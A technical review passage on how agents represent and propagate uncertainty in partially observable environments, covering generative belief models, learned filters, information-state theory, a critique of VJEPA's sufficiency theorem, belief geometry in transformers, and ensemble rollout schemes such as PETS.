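Most of a particle filter's work is turning old hypotheses into new ones. A generative model conditioned on the history can instead draw new hypotheses from scratch each time, without a likelihood, weights or resampling.

*Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (Quilter, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, BeliefDiffusion, for an agent that must reach a goal in an unfamiliar maze. The agent senses only its heading and its position relative to the goal, so it discovers walls by running into them. A diffusion model, trained on recorded histories paired with the true maps, generates ten possible maps of the 8 × 8 cells around the agent, and a search algorithm finds a path through each. The planner then merges the ten maps, marking a cell as a wall if enough of them have a wall there,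 and follows the path that does best on the merged map.

On 100 new mazes, BeliefDiffusion reached the goal in 47.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 20.4 per cent for a deterministic network that predicted one map and 45.5 per cent for an agent with a recurrent memory, trained by trial and error for 500 million steps. Much of the large gain over the deterministic network comes from having several hypotheses. BeliefDiffusion's success rate was 33.0 per cent with one sampled map, 45.5 with five, 47.3 with ten and 46.7 with fifteen. Its gain over the recurrent agent is small, and its main advantage there is that it needed far less data. It reached 45.8 per cent with a million recorded steps, although it needed the true maps to learn from.

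Merging the maps cell by cell discards information about which cell values occur together. If five maps have a wall on the left and an opening on the right, and five have the reverse, the merged map has either two walls or two openings, depending on the threshold, and none of the ten maps has either combination. The sampled maps can also contradict what the agent has observed. In a test with random walks, they showed 97.1 per cent of the cells the agent had crossed as empty and 95.9 per cent of the cells it had bumped into as walls. An exact Bayes update would rule out every map that conflicts with a certain observation.

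*3D-Belief* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) deals with the second problem by storing what the agent has seen. The model represents a scene as a three-dimensional cloud of small coloured blobs, each with a position, a shape, an opacity and a code for its meaning. Some blobs come from observation and the rest are generated. When a new image arrives, the model adds to the observed blobs, discards the generated ones and samples new ones that fit the observed ones. A planner can sample several complete scenes, render the view along each candidate path and look for the target object in the renderings.

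In 135 simulated houses that the model had not seen in training, 3D-Belief found the target object in 59.17 per cent of episodes. Gemini 3.0, a general-purpose model from Google that chose its moves from the camera images, succeeded in 45.00 per cent. The paths of 3D-Belief were only slightly more efficient, scoring 39.07 against 37.81 on a measure that combines success with path length. On a real robot in a mock apartment, 3D-Belief succeeded in 55.56 per cent of attempts and Gemini in 23.08 per cent. These percentages match 5 successes in 9 attempts and 3 in 13, so there may have been few trials. 3D-Belief assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so if someone carries the red mug to another room, the observed blobs still place it on the table.

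### A model written as code

A filter needs a transition model and an observation model, but these don't have to be neural networks. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes them as short programs. The paper's system, Pinductor, gives the language model a task description, a list of the state variables, and ten recorded episodes without the hidden states. The language model proposes programs for the starting state, transitions, observations and rewards. Pinductor scores each proposal on the recordings and prompts the language model to revise it using the worst mismatches.

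The states are discrete and the rules explicit, but there are too many possible states to list, so Pinductor approximates the filter with particles. The observation program usually outputs one definite observation, which would give zero probability to every particle that is wrong in any detail. Six and colleagues instead compute a distance $d$ between the predicted and actual observations and weight each particle by $\exp(-d/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ sets the tolerance, so particles that are nearly right keep some weight. Someone has to write the distance function by hand for each kind of task.

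The score is the average log-likelihood of each observation under the belief after it has been updated on that observation. This is the reconstruction term of the evidence lower bound without the KL term. A transition program that scatters the particles too widely therefore lowers the score only slightly if some particles land on states that fit the observation.

Pinductor and DreamerV3 started from the same demonstrations, and Pinductor did about as well overall after three episodes of its own interaction as DreamerV3 did after 1,000. Pinductor did better in a maze with lava and in easy Minesweeper, but worse in two other mazes. Its closest rival, POMDP Coder, also uses a language model but can look up the hidden states after each episode. On easy Minesweeper, Pinductor had an average reward of 0.68, compared with 0.72 for POMDP Coder.

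Running the correct rules through Pinductor's filter and planner shows which failures come from the model. In a block-stacking game, Pinductor won 60 per cent of episodes and POMDP Coder 100 per cent. With the correct rules, Pinductor's filter and planner won 97 per cent, so most of its losses were due to wrong rules, in particular a rule about the gripper at the end of the row, which the demonstrations did not settle. On harder Minesweeper boards the correct rules failed too, so better programs could not have helped. The language model is also inconsistent. When Six and colleagues sent the same request for the stacking game fifty times, 36 per cent of the replies were exactly right.

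### Capacity, cost and gaps in the data

| Design | Beliefs it can represent | Cost of an update | When an observation is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman layers, KalMamba | One Gaussian in latent space | A few operations per latent dimension, parallel over time in training | Skip the update; the variance grows by the learned noise |
| Learned particle filters | Any shape, if the particles cover it | One transition and one weight per particle | Skip the weighting; the particles spread |
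| BeliefDiffusion, 3D-Belief | Several whole maps or scenes | A run of a diffusion model per hypothesis | The belief stays as it was |
| Pinductor | Any shape over listed variables | As for particles, plus language-model calls while learning | As for particles |

A Kalman design is the natural choice when sensors are noisy, decisions are frequent and the possible states lie close together. Particles suit problems with a few hidden variables and several separate possibilities, such as which floor the robot is on, but they scale poorly to latent states with hundreds of dimensions. The generative designs handle much larger hidden objects, such as a whole room, but each new belief requires running a large network. They also have no transition model for the hidden part, so their uncertainty does not grow while the agent looks away. Code needs the least data and is the easiest to inspect, but someone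 must be able to name the state's variables. Pinductor did poorly in a preliminary test on balancing a pole, which has continuous observations.

A late observation is harder to handle than a missing one because it describes a past state. A filter that stores its old beliefs can apply the observation to the belief from that time, then predict forward to the present. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) does this for teams of robots that receive each other's positions over a slow network. A GRU, trained on recordings without delays, predicts how each teammate moves, and a Kalman update corrects the prediction when a message arrives. The filter predicts forward from a copy of its stored state, so errors made while waiting never enter the stored state. When several messages arrive together, it applies them in order. Handling a six-step delay takes about 0.007 seconds of computation,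 and the robots' existing policies need no retraining.

The benefit of filtering depended on how quickly a small error leads to a fall. In a simulated two-legged walker, the policy without the filter collapsed at the shortest delays, while the policy with it kept the walker's gait over a much wider range of delays. With noisy observations, the Kalman correction also helped the walker far more than the GRU's predictions did alone. In a wire-steering task, the correction made almost no difference, and a Kalman filter with a simple hand-written motion model did as well as the learned one.

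This filter estimates uncertainty crudely. To save time, Mednikov and Gal leave the GRU's dynamics out of the variance calculation, so the variance grows by a fixed amount at each step whatever the robot is doing. A walker in mid-stumble gets the same variance as one standing still. The policy does not receive the variance, so this affects only the size of the corrections, but it would mislead a planner that used the variance to decide how careful to be.

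## When a learned summary of the past can replace a belief

The filters in the last section store a belief in a recognisable form, such as a mean and a variance, a set of particles or ten sampled maps. In many other agents, a network compresses the history into a vector whose numbers have no predefined meaning. This vector can still replace a belief if it lets the agent predict the right things, and how much it has to predict can be stated fairly exactly.

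### State as a set of predictions

A belief gives probabilities to hidden states, which recordings never contain. A predictive state representation, an idea from the early 2000s, instead describes the state as a list of forecasts. Each forecast gives the probability of certain observations if the agent takes certain actions.

The tiger problem needs only one forecast. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent will hear the tiger on the left if it listens now. If $p$ is the belief that the tiger is on the left, then $q = 0.15 + 0.7p$. Substituting this into Bayes' rule eliminates $p$ altogether:

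$$q' = 1 - \frac{0.1275}{q} \;\;\text{after a sound from the left}, \qquad q' = \frac{0.1275}{1-q} \;\;\text{after one from the right}$$

The constant is 0.85 × 0.15. If $q$ starts at 0.5, two sounds from the left raise it to 0.745 and then 0.829, which correspond to the beliefs 0.85 and 0.97 that the exact filter computes. The rules don't refer to the tiger, and someone could estimate the constant from recordings of the sounds alone.

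Other problems need forecasts that reach further ahead. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins partway and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees 1 then 0 also gives the next symbol a 50 per cent chance of being 0, but gives the symbol after it only a 25 per cent chance. A state made only of one-step forecasts would be the same in both cases, so it could not give the right probabilities for the second symbol in both.

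### Two conditions for an information state

Predicting every observation is more than an agent needs in order to act well, and it may not be enough either, because the forecasts need not cover the reward. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions that are sufficient. Let $z_t$ be a summary of the history $h_t$. It is an information state if, for every history and every action $a_t$,

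$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid z_t, a_t], \qquad P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The summary $z_t$ must predict the reward and the next summary as accurately as the full history does. A planner can then treat $z_t$ as the state of an ordinary MDP. The proof uses the same backward induction as the proof for beliefs, with $z_t$ in place of the belief.

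The self-prediction condition alone does not make a summary useful, because a summary that is always zero predicts its own next value perfectly. The reward condition excludes this summary unless the reward does not depend on the past.

An information state can be much simpler than a belief. Subramanian and colleagues describe a machine whose wear can be seen only by paying for an inspection. The machine's condition at the last inspection and the time since then together form an information state. An agent can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears out, but it would need to know that to compute a belief.

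They also show that a summary can meet both conditions without predicting the next observation. Suppose the state has two parts that evolve independently, and the reward depends only on the first. The first part alone is then an information state, although the agent observes both. The second part might be a television showing static in the corner of the robot's view. A model that reconstructs images, such as an RSSM, is trained to meet a stronger requirement than self-prediction. It must be able to update its summary from the old value, the action and the new observation, and the summary must also predict the next observation. Such a summary always predicts its own next value, but it still has to predict the reward as well, and it uses capacity to represent the television.

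A learned summary will meet the conditions only approximately. If it is wrong about the expected reward by at most $\varepsilon$, and about the distribution of its next value by at most $\delta$, the error in the value function at time $t$ is at most

$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon + \rho_{t+1}\,\delta + \alpha_{t+1},$$

and a policy computed from the summary loses at most $2\alpha_t$. Here $\rho_{t+1}$ measures how much the value function varies. If $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, $\rho_{t+1}$ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and both errors at 0.01, the guaranteed loss over 10 decisions is at most 0.65. Over 100 decisions the bound is 51.5 out of a possible 100, which is hardly a guarantee. Both errors also have to be small for every history, whereas training measures them on average over the recorded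 ones. The result is still useful as a recipe, because it names two quantities to minimise, and Subramanian and colleagues build a learning algorithm that does so.

### VJEPA: forecasts of embeddings

Huang's VJEPA is a JEPA that predicts a distribution, and it trains without reconstructing observations and without rewards. One encoder turns the observations so far into a vector $Z_t$. A predictor outputs a distribution $p$ over the embedding of a later observation. A second encoder, whose weights trail those of the first as a moving average, reads that later observation and supplies the training target, which is itself a Gaussian $q$. The loss is

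$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim q(\cdot \mid x_{t+\Delta})}\big[-\log p(Z \mid Z_t)\big] + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q(Z \mid x_{t+\Delta}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

Huang draws the target at random from $q$ instead of using its mean, to prevent variance collapse in the predictor.

Huang calls the predicted distribution a belief, but a footnote explains that it is a forecast over representations, not a posterior over the true states of the environment. $Z_t$ is a single vector, so its values have to encode any uncertainty about the present, as the count of sounds does in the tiger problem. VJEPA has no likelihood and therefore no Bayesian update. When a new observation arrives, the encoder computes a new vector. Like an RSSM's prior, VJEPA's forecast need not match the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state.

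### Testing the sufficiency theorem

Huang argues that $Z_t$ can still be all an optimal agent needs. Huang calls $Z_t$ sufficient for control if, for any sequence of actions fixed in advance, the distribution of total future cost is the same given $Z_t$ as given the full history. The theorem is that, under this condition, some optimal policy depends on the history only through $Z_t$.

A variant of the tiger problem is a counterexample. The agent doesn't know which side the tiger is on. It can leave for a reward of 0, wait for −1, or open a door for +10 or −100. Leaving or opening a door ends the game. If a lamp above the doors is on, waiting one step opens a window that shows the tiger, but if the lamp is off, waiting reveals nothing.

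Among plans fixed in advance, leaving gives 0, waiting and then leaving gives −1, and waiting and then opening the left door gives 9 or −101 with equal probability. These results are the same whether the lamp is on or off, as are those of every other fixed plan. A summary that omits the lamp therefore satisfies the definition, provided that it records what the window shows later. But the best first action depends on the lamp. The agent should wait, look, and open the safe door for a certain 9 if the lamp is on, and leave at once if it is off. When the lamp is on half the time, an agent that uses it earns 4.5 on average, while an agent that doesn't can average at most 4, by always waiting.

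So the theorem fails as stated. Its definition compares only plans that ignore what the agent observes along the way, and such plans do not benefit from the window. Huang's proof sketch, however, relies on dynamic programming, in which later actions can depend on later observations.

Fixed action sequences are only part of the problem. A predictive state representation also uses them, but it would keep the lamp, because the forecast "if I wait, I will see the tiger on the left" has probability 0.5 with the lamp on and 0 with it off. The definition loses the lamp because it keeps the costs and drops the observations. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) studied the general question in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They compared equivalence of states under fixed action sequences with bisimulation, which is stricter, and found that the relation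 between the two depends on how much the agent can observe and in what way.

Huang's paper derives its weaker condition from a stronger one. Under the stronger condition, once $Z_t$ and the planned actions are known, the rest of the history must add nothing to the forecast of the future latent states, not just of the costs. This rules out the counterexample. With the lamp on, the next latent state after waiting is "tiger left" or "tiger right", and with the lamp off it is "still unknown", so a $Z_t$ that omits the lamp cannot forecast it. If the stronger condition holds at every step and the cost can be read from the latent states, both of Subramanian and colleagues' conditions follow, and so does the theorem's conclusion, but the paper mistakenly argues from the weaker condition.

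An encoder that maps every history to the same code satisfies the stronger condition, just like the summary that is always zero. Only the requirement that costs be readable from the latent excludes this encoder, and VJEPA's loss contains no costs.

Nothing else in the loss rules out collapse. For a given spread of the target Gaussian, the prediction term cannot fall below that Gaussian's entropy, and a constant encoder reaches this minimum because every target is the same. The KL term is also lowest when every target has mean zero. A constant code would therefore be the best solution if training could adjust both encoders freely. Huang proves that no global optimum has a collapsed context encoder, but the proof assumes that the target encoder gives different outputs for different inputs, which is in doubt when one encoder's weights follow the other's. In practice the slow target encoder has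 to prevent collapse, as it does in earlier JEPAs. LeWorldModel's regularizer is safer because it spreads out the latent states over the whole dataset, whereas VJEPA's KL term pulls each one towards the same distribution.

Huang's formulation also makes $Z_t$ a function of the past observations but not the past actions. In the four-square corridor, where all the squares but the goal look alike, an agent that has been moving east and one that has been moving west can have identical observations, so no such encoder could tell their situations apart. This problem is easier to fix, by giving the encoder the past actions too.

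Huang's claim that training can produce a sufficient summary of the past assumes that a true information state exists, that the networks are flexible enough to represent it and its transitions, and that training comes close to the global optimum over many prediction horizons. Huang describes this as an idealised regime. The VJEPA experiments fall outside it wherever the future can branch, because they use a single Gaussian.

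### Multiplying in a second expert

BJEPA, Huang's Bayesian variant, multiplies the forecast by a second distribution over the same embeddings and rescales the product:

$$p(Z \mid Z_t, \eta) \propto p_{\text{dynamics}}(Z \mid Z_t)\; p_{\text{prior}}(Z \mid \eta)$$

The extra information $\eta$ can be a goal image, a region to avoid or some other constraint. Huang argues that this design could let an agent learn the dynamics once and then take on new tasks by replacing the second distribution.

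Combining a Gaussian forecast with a Gaussian goal uses the same arithmetic as a Kalman update. A forecast of $N(0, 4)$ and a goal of $N(2, 1)$ combine to $N(1.6, 0.8)$, the same result that a sensor reading of 2 gave in the earlier example. But unlike a sensor reading, a goal is not evidence of where the object is. The product describes states that are both likely and wanted, which a planner can aim for, but the goal itself doesn't make the object any more likely to end up at 1.6. The product's variance also can't be used to detect a conflict between the forecast and the goal because, as in a Kalman filter, it doesn't depend on how far apart the two means are.

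### The noisy-television experiment

Huang tested these models on an artificial system. Each observation has 20 numbers, which mix a four-dimensional signal that rotates steadily, a four-dimensional distractor that drifts at random, and a little sensor noise. The latent state has only four dimensions, too few to hold both the signal and the distractor. After training, Huang used linear regression to predict the signal from each model's latent state. The scores below are $R^2$ on test data, the share of the signal's variation that the regression explains.

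| Model | No distractor | Distractor scale 4 | Distractor scale 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, reconstructs the current observation | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.499 |
| Predictor of the next observation | 0.999 | 0.756 | 0.578 |
| JEPA, point prediction | 0.930 | 0.999 | 0.930 |
| VJEPA | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.870 |
| BJEPA | 0.981 | 0.899 | 0.841 |

The two models that have to produce observations lose much of the signal as the distractor grows, while the three that predict embeddings keep most of it. This is good evidence for predicting in latent space, at least in a linear system, but not for predicting a distribution, since the plain JEPA did best at the highest noise. The JEPA's scores with no distractor and with the largest one are identical to three decimals on both the training and test data, so one pair of scores is probably a copying error.

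The experiment does not test the sufficiency theorem. At every step, twenty readings with almost no sensor noise determine the eight hidden numbers, so the models need no memory, and each encoder sees only the current observation. The experiment also involves no choice of actions. VJEPA's scores would be the same if its predicted variances were badly wrong, because the regression uses only its predicted mean. BJEPA's variances affect its scores because they set the weights for averaging the forecast with the prior, but the experiment does not check whether the variances are right.

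### Belief geometry in transformers

The theory specifies when a summary would be good enough, but not whether training finds one. The clearest evidence on that question comes from transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which each position in a sequence can use information from all earlier positions. Researchers train small transformers on artificial sequences generated by a known hidden process, so they can compute the correct belief after every symbol and look for it in the network.

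Shai and colleagues trained their network only to predict the next symbol. Their main test used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the beliefs this process can produce form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 activations in the network's last layer for every possible input and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the correct belief. The regression reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it was not a by-product of the architecture. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points all fell to the centre of the triangle.

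A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The network's last layer alone did not contain the beliefs, but the activations of all its layers together did. Distances between pairs of beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between their representations in the network, while distances between next-symbol forecasts explained 31 per cent. The network had kept distinctions that did not help it predict the next symbol but did help it predict later ones, as a predictive state must.

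*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compared a transformer's outputs with the exact filter on hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. These had five hidden states and five symbols. Every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with random probabilities, so the transformer could not memorise the answers. The sequence began with a header encoding those probabilities, followed by the symbols. The main score was the average gap, in bits, between the entropy of the transformer's prediction and the entropy of the exact one. For comparison, five equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2.32 bits.

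A transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on sequences of 20 symbols, had an average error of 0.000075 bits at that length. The error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 symbols and 0.0288 bits on 50. The error at 50 symbols was almost 400 times the error at the training length but still small, and the growth was smooth, with no jump just beyond the training length. Renaming the hidden states in the header left the error unchanged. A network that had learned a fixed calculation for 20 steps would probably have failed sooner.

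Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, as 90/10 and 10/90 do, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the distributions directly. They report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These can't both be averages over the same predictions, because an average KL divergence that small limits the average total variation distance to about 0.007, but either figure would mean a close match.

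The paper also describes the network's prediction target inconsistently, as the next symbol in one passage and as the distribution over the hidden state in another. If the target was the next symbol, the transformer learned to form a belief without being trained to output one. If it was the distribution over the hidden state, the network was trained to output a belief directly. Either way, the header gave the network the rules, so the experiment tests whether a transformer can filter with a known model. A world model also has to learn its rules from recordings.

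### Which networks can filter

Agarwal and colleagues ran the same test on other architectures. The average error was 0.049 bits for a transformer, 0.024 for Mamba and 0.411 for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. A plain feedforward network that received the whole sequence at once had an error of 0.40. In another task, where the network had to work out a fixed random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, the LSTM did as well as the transformer and Mamba. The pairing never changes, so this task needs only the update step of a Bayes filter. Tracking a hidden Markov model also needs the predict step. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot carry a belief forward as the hidden state changes.

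That conclusion probably doesn't transfer to the RSSM, even though the RSSM's memory is a GRU, a close relative of the LSTM. The LSTM in this test had to read a new transition matrix from the header each time and apply it to its belief, while a GRU in a world model can learn the dynamics of its one environment in its weights. The results also depend heavily on the setup. The transformer in this comparison has 2.7 million parameters, about as many as the one that reached 0.000075 bits, yet its error is some 650 times larger. A single failed training run therefore doesn't show that an architecture is incapable of the task.

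### Decoding a belief and using it

A regression that recovers the belief from a network's activations shows that they contain the information, but not that the network's predictions depend on it in that form. To test this dependence, an experimenter would have to change the activations so that the decoded belief moves from, say, 0.85 to 0.5, and check that the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. Shai and colleagues' controls rule out artefacts of the regression but don't test this dependence.

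Matching outputs is stronger evidence in one respect. If a network's predictions are right after every possible sequence, it must retain whatever distinguishes one belief from another, because some later prediction will depend on it. But this doesn't show where the network holds the belief. Agarwal and colleagues also disabled parts of their transformer. Without attention in the top two layers, the error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length but rose to 0.56 bits at 30 symbols and 1.79 at 50. Attention in those layers is therefore necessary for filtering over long sequences, but the belief may not be held there, since a network also needs many components that hold no belief. Mamba's final-layer activations fall into five clusters, one per hidden state, which is again evidence that the state can be decoded.

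Transformers raise a further difficulty because they don't have to compress the past into a single state. Each position can look back at the activations of all earlier positions, so a belief found at one position need not be a sufficient summary by itself. The network could recompute what it needs from the whole history at every step. Dreamer's policy, by contrast, receives only the pair $(h, z)$, so any belief it uses must be encoded there, and it has no access to anything the pair omits. A policy that also receives the raw history can score highly while ignoring the latent, so its score is not evidence about the latent.

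These sequence experiments all use small networks and synthetic data, because nobody can compute the correct belief for ordinary text. They show that training for prediction can produce a belief, but they can't show how far this holds for large language models or for world models trained on video.

### What a sufficient summary may leave out

An information state is sufficient for a particular reward function. Suppose the office robot is rewarded for reaching the right room, and a corridor floor is sometimes wet. If a wet floor doesn't slow the robot down, a summary can satisfy both conditions without recording whether the floor is wet. If someone then adds a rule that the robot must keep off wet floors because it leaves tracks, the planner can't apply the rule. The latent state doesn't distinguish wet floors from dry ones, even though the model's predictions under the old reward were perfect.

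This limits what BJEPA's interchangeable second expert can do. A prior over embeddings can favour some embeddings over others, but it can't distinguish wet floors from dry ones if both have the same embedding. VJEPA doesn't tie its latent to one reward, but its objective lets the encoder drop anything that doesn't help predict future embeddings. Huang presents this as an advantage because it removes noise, though a spill that appears without warning and dries without consequence would also count as noise under that objective.

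Training on reconstruction instead does not guarantee that the latent state keeps the facts that matter, as the earlier RSSM experiments with hidden objects and with driving showed. A designer who knows which facts matter can test for each one by training a small classifier to recover it from the latent state, both after an observation and after several predicted steps. This test does not cover facts that nobody thought to list.

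## Carrying uncertainty forward over many steps

A planner that compares twenty-step plans needs a distribution over the latent state at step 20, but most world models are trained to predict only the next state. Several methods can turn one-step distributions into a long forecast, and two reasonable ones applied to the same models can give forecasts whose widths differ more than fourfold. The width depends largely on whether the method treats an unknown factor as fixed for the whole forecast or draws it again at random at every step.

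### Chaining one-step distributions

Fix a sequence of actions and write $p_h(z_{t+h} \mid z_t)$ for the distribution $h$ steps ahead. Then

$$p_h(z_{t+h} \mid z_t) = \int p(z_{t+h} \mid z_{t+h-1}, a_{t+h-1})\; p_{h-1}(z_{t+h-1} \mid z_t)\; dz_{t+h-1}$$

Averaging the one-step transition distribution over the forecast for one step gives the forecast for the next. This is the predict step of the Bayes filter, applied to a forecast instead of a belief, and a form of the Chapman–Kolmogorov relation. The relation holds wherever the interval is split, so a 12-step forecast and an 8-step forecast also combine into a 20-step one.

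Chaining one-step forecasts correctly requires a Markov latent state. Suppose a ball rolls one unit per step in a fixed direction, left or right with equal probability, and the latent state records only its position. The best one-step forecast from that state gives each direction a probability of one half. Chaining this forecast draws a new direction at every step. After 20 steps, the forecast is centred on the starting point with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, while the real ball is 20 units away. If the state also includes the velocity, the chained forecast is correct.

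Even with a correct model, the dynamics determine how quickly uncertainty grows. Take a one-dimensional state that follows $z' = az + w$, where the noise $w$ has variance 0.01. Each step multiplies the variance by $a^2$ and adds 0.01, so a forecast that starts from a known state has variance

$$v_h = 0.01 \cdot \frac{1 - a^{2h}}{1 - a^2}$$

for $a \neq 1$, and $0.01h$ for $a = 1$. The standard deviations are:

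| Steps ahead | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 25.6 |

With $a = 0.9$ the system settles towards zero, like a damped pendulum, and the effects of old disturbances die out as fast as new ones arrive. With $a = 1.1$ it moves away from zero, like an unbalanced pole, and the effect of every early disturbance keeps growing. Similarly, an initial standard deviation of 0.1 in the estimate of the present state shrinks to 0.012 after 20 steps in the stable system and grows to 0.67 in the unstable one.

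All three systems are equally predictable one step ahead, so a model's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of its long forecasts. Small errors in the model can also noticeably change long forecasts. If the true $a$ is 1.1 and the model has learned 1.08, its forecast for step 20 has a standard deviation of 1.12 instead of 1.45.

### Moment matching, sampling and direct prediction

Nonlinear models usually need an approximation, such as linearization, which replaces the model with a straight line around the current mean. The predicted distribution can then be much too narrow. If $z' = z^2$ and the current state is $N(0,1)$, the slope at the mean is zero, so linearization predicts exactly 0 with no uncertainty, while the true next state has mean 1 and variance 2.

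Moment matching computes that mean and variance correctly and then substitutes the Gaussian that has them, here $N(1, 2)$. The centre and width are right, although this Gaussian gives a 24 per cent probability to negative values, which a square cannot take. The best-known use of the method is PILCO, which Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe as a way to learn robot controllers from very few trials. Its model is a Gaussian process, which gives a probability distribution over all the functions that could have produced the recorded transitions, so its variance is larger far from the data. The process predicts the change $\Delta$ in the state, and the variance for the next step is

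$$v' = v + \text{Var}(\Delta) + 2\,\text{Cov}(z, \Delta)$$

The covariance term lets the forecast narrow. In the linear system with $a = 0.9$, the change is $-0.1z + w$, so $\text{Var}(\Delta)$ is $0.01v + 0.01$ and the covariance is $-0.1v$. The total variance is then $0.81v + 0.01$, which agrees with the exact calculation.

Moment matching expresses the expected cost as a smooth formula in the controller's parameters. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) lists smoother gradients and fewer local optima as the advantages of moment matching over sampling. Moment matching fails when the future splits into separate routes, because the next prediction starts from a Gaussian centred between them.

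A sampled rollout avoids this by drawing each next state and feeding it back into the model, as an RSSM does when it predicts the outcome of a plan. Many rollouts approximate $p_h$, whatever its shape. Exact formulas are impractical for a Gaussian mixture. Even in the easiest case, with fixed weights and linear means, two components become four after two steps and more than a million after twenty. In a neural mixture the weights also depend on the random intermediate states, so Huang represents the chained distribution with samples.

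Sampling takes one run of the model per step of each rollout, and a small set of samples gives inexact estimates. With 20 rollouts, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16 per cent. Each rollout also feeds the model's predictions back in as inputs, so it can drift away from the training data. Deisenroth and colleagues point out that predictions there become essentially arbitrary, and that a deterministic model does not indicate when this happens.

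Direct prediction skips the intermediate states. A network receives the current latent state and the planned actions and outputs the distribution over the latent state at a chosen horizon in one pass, so it never takes its own predictions as input. However, it has to learn the combined effect of many actions at once, and it cannot forecast beyond the horizons it was trained on. Its forecasts for different horizons may also be inconsistent with each other.

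### When the model itself is uncertain

These methods would all forecast correctly, up to their approximations, if the one-step distribution were correct, but a learned variance does not show where that distribution is wrong. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, note that the variance from a single network takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data.

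Their agent PETS uses an ensemble, in this case five networks. Each trains on its own bootstrap sample, which has as many transitions as the full dataset but is drawn from it with replacement, so some transitions appear several times and others not at all. The networks agree where data is plentiful and tend to diverge where it is scarce. Member $e$ predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, and the variance of the equal mixture of $E$ members splits in two:

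$$\text{Var}(z') = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \sigma_e^2 + \frac{1}{E}\sum_e (\mu_e - \bar\mu)^2$$

The average noise variance across the ensemble estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the members' means estimates epistemic uncertainty. If five members predict means of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, each with noise variance 0.01, the epistemic variance is 0.044 and the total is 0.054. About four fifths of the total variance is epistemic and would shrink with more data.

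The arithmetic is the same as for a mixture density network, but a gap between the means has a different interpretation. The components of a mixture network are trained together to cover different outcomes, so a gap indicates that more than one outcome may be possible. Each ensemble member is trained to predict the whole distribution, so disagreement between members indicates that the data does not determine what that distribution is.

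Monte Carlo dropout, which Becker and Neumann used with the VRKN, gets several models out of one network. This avoids training several networks, but it still needs several forward passes, and the dropout rate has to be chosen. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents DPETS, which combines dropout with PETS-style sampling. DPETS reached the target score on a robot-arm pushing task in 39 per cent fewer episodes than PETS, and on a pendulum in three episodes instead of four. These figures come from only three trials per task.

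Ensembles and dropout both compare models that share a design and most of their training data. These models can make the same mistake, so low disagreement between them does not guarantee a small error.

### One model per rollout or a new one at each step

Rolling out an ensemble requires choosing which member predicts each step. Chua and colleagues define two schemes for this. TS1 picks a random member at every step, while TS∞ picks one at the start and keeps it for the whole rollout.

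Suppose the ensemble members differ only in a constant drift that each adds to the state at every step. The drifts have a standard deviation of 0.1 across members. Under TS∞ the same drift accumulates for 20 steps, so the spread is 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. Under TS1 each step uses a newly drawn drift, and the drifts partly cancel, so the spread is $\sqrt{20}$ × 0.1, or about 0.45. If the world has one fixed drift that the agent does not know, TS∞ gives the right spread and TS1 gives one that is much too narrow.

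TS∞ also lets us separate noise from disagreement between members. If we add noise of variance 0.01 per step to the example, with the state otherwise carried over unchanged, then after 20 steps the rollouts that share a member have a variance of 0.2 around their own average, which comes from the noise. The averages of the different members have a variance of 4.0, which comes from the disagreement. Under TS1, noise and disagreement each contribute 0.2, and we can't separate them using the final states because the rollouts aren't grouped by member. The separation under TS∞ is imperfect with few samples. PETS uses 20 rollouts and five members, so each member's average covers only four rollouts and still contains a quarter of the noise variance.

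Like TS1, PILCO treats errors at different steps as if they were unrelated. Deisenroth and colleagues treat uncertainty about the model as noise, and PILCO averages over the possible functions again at every step.

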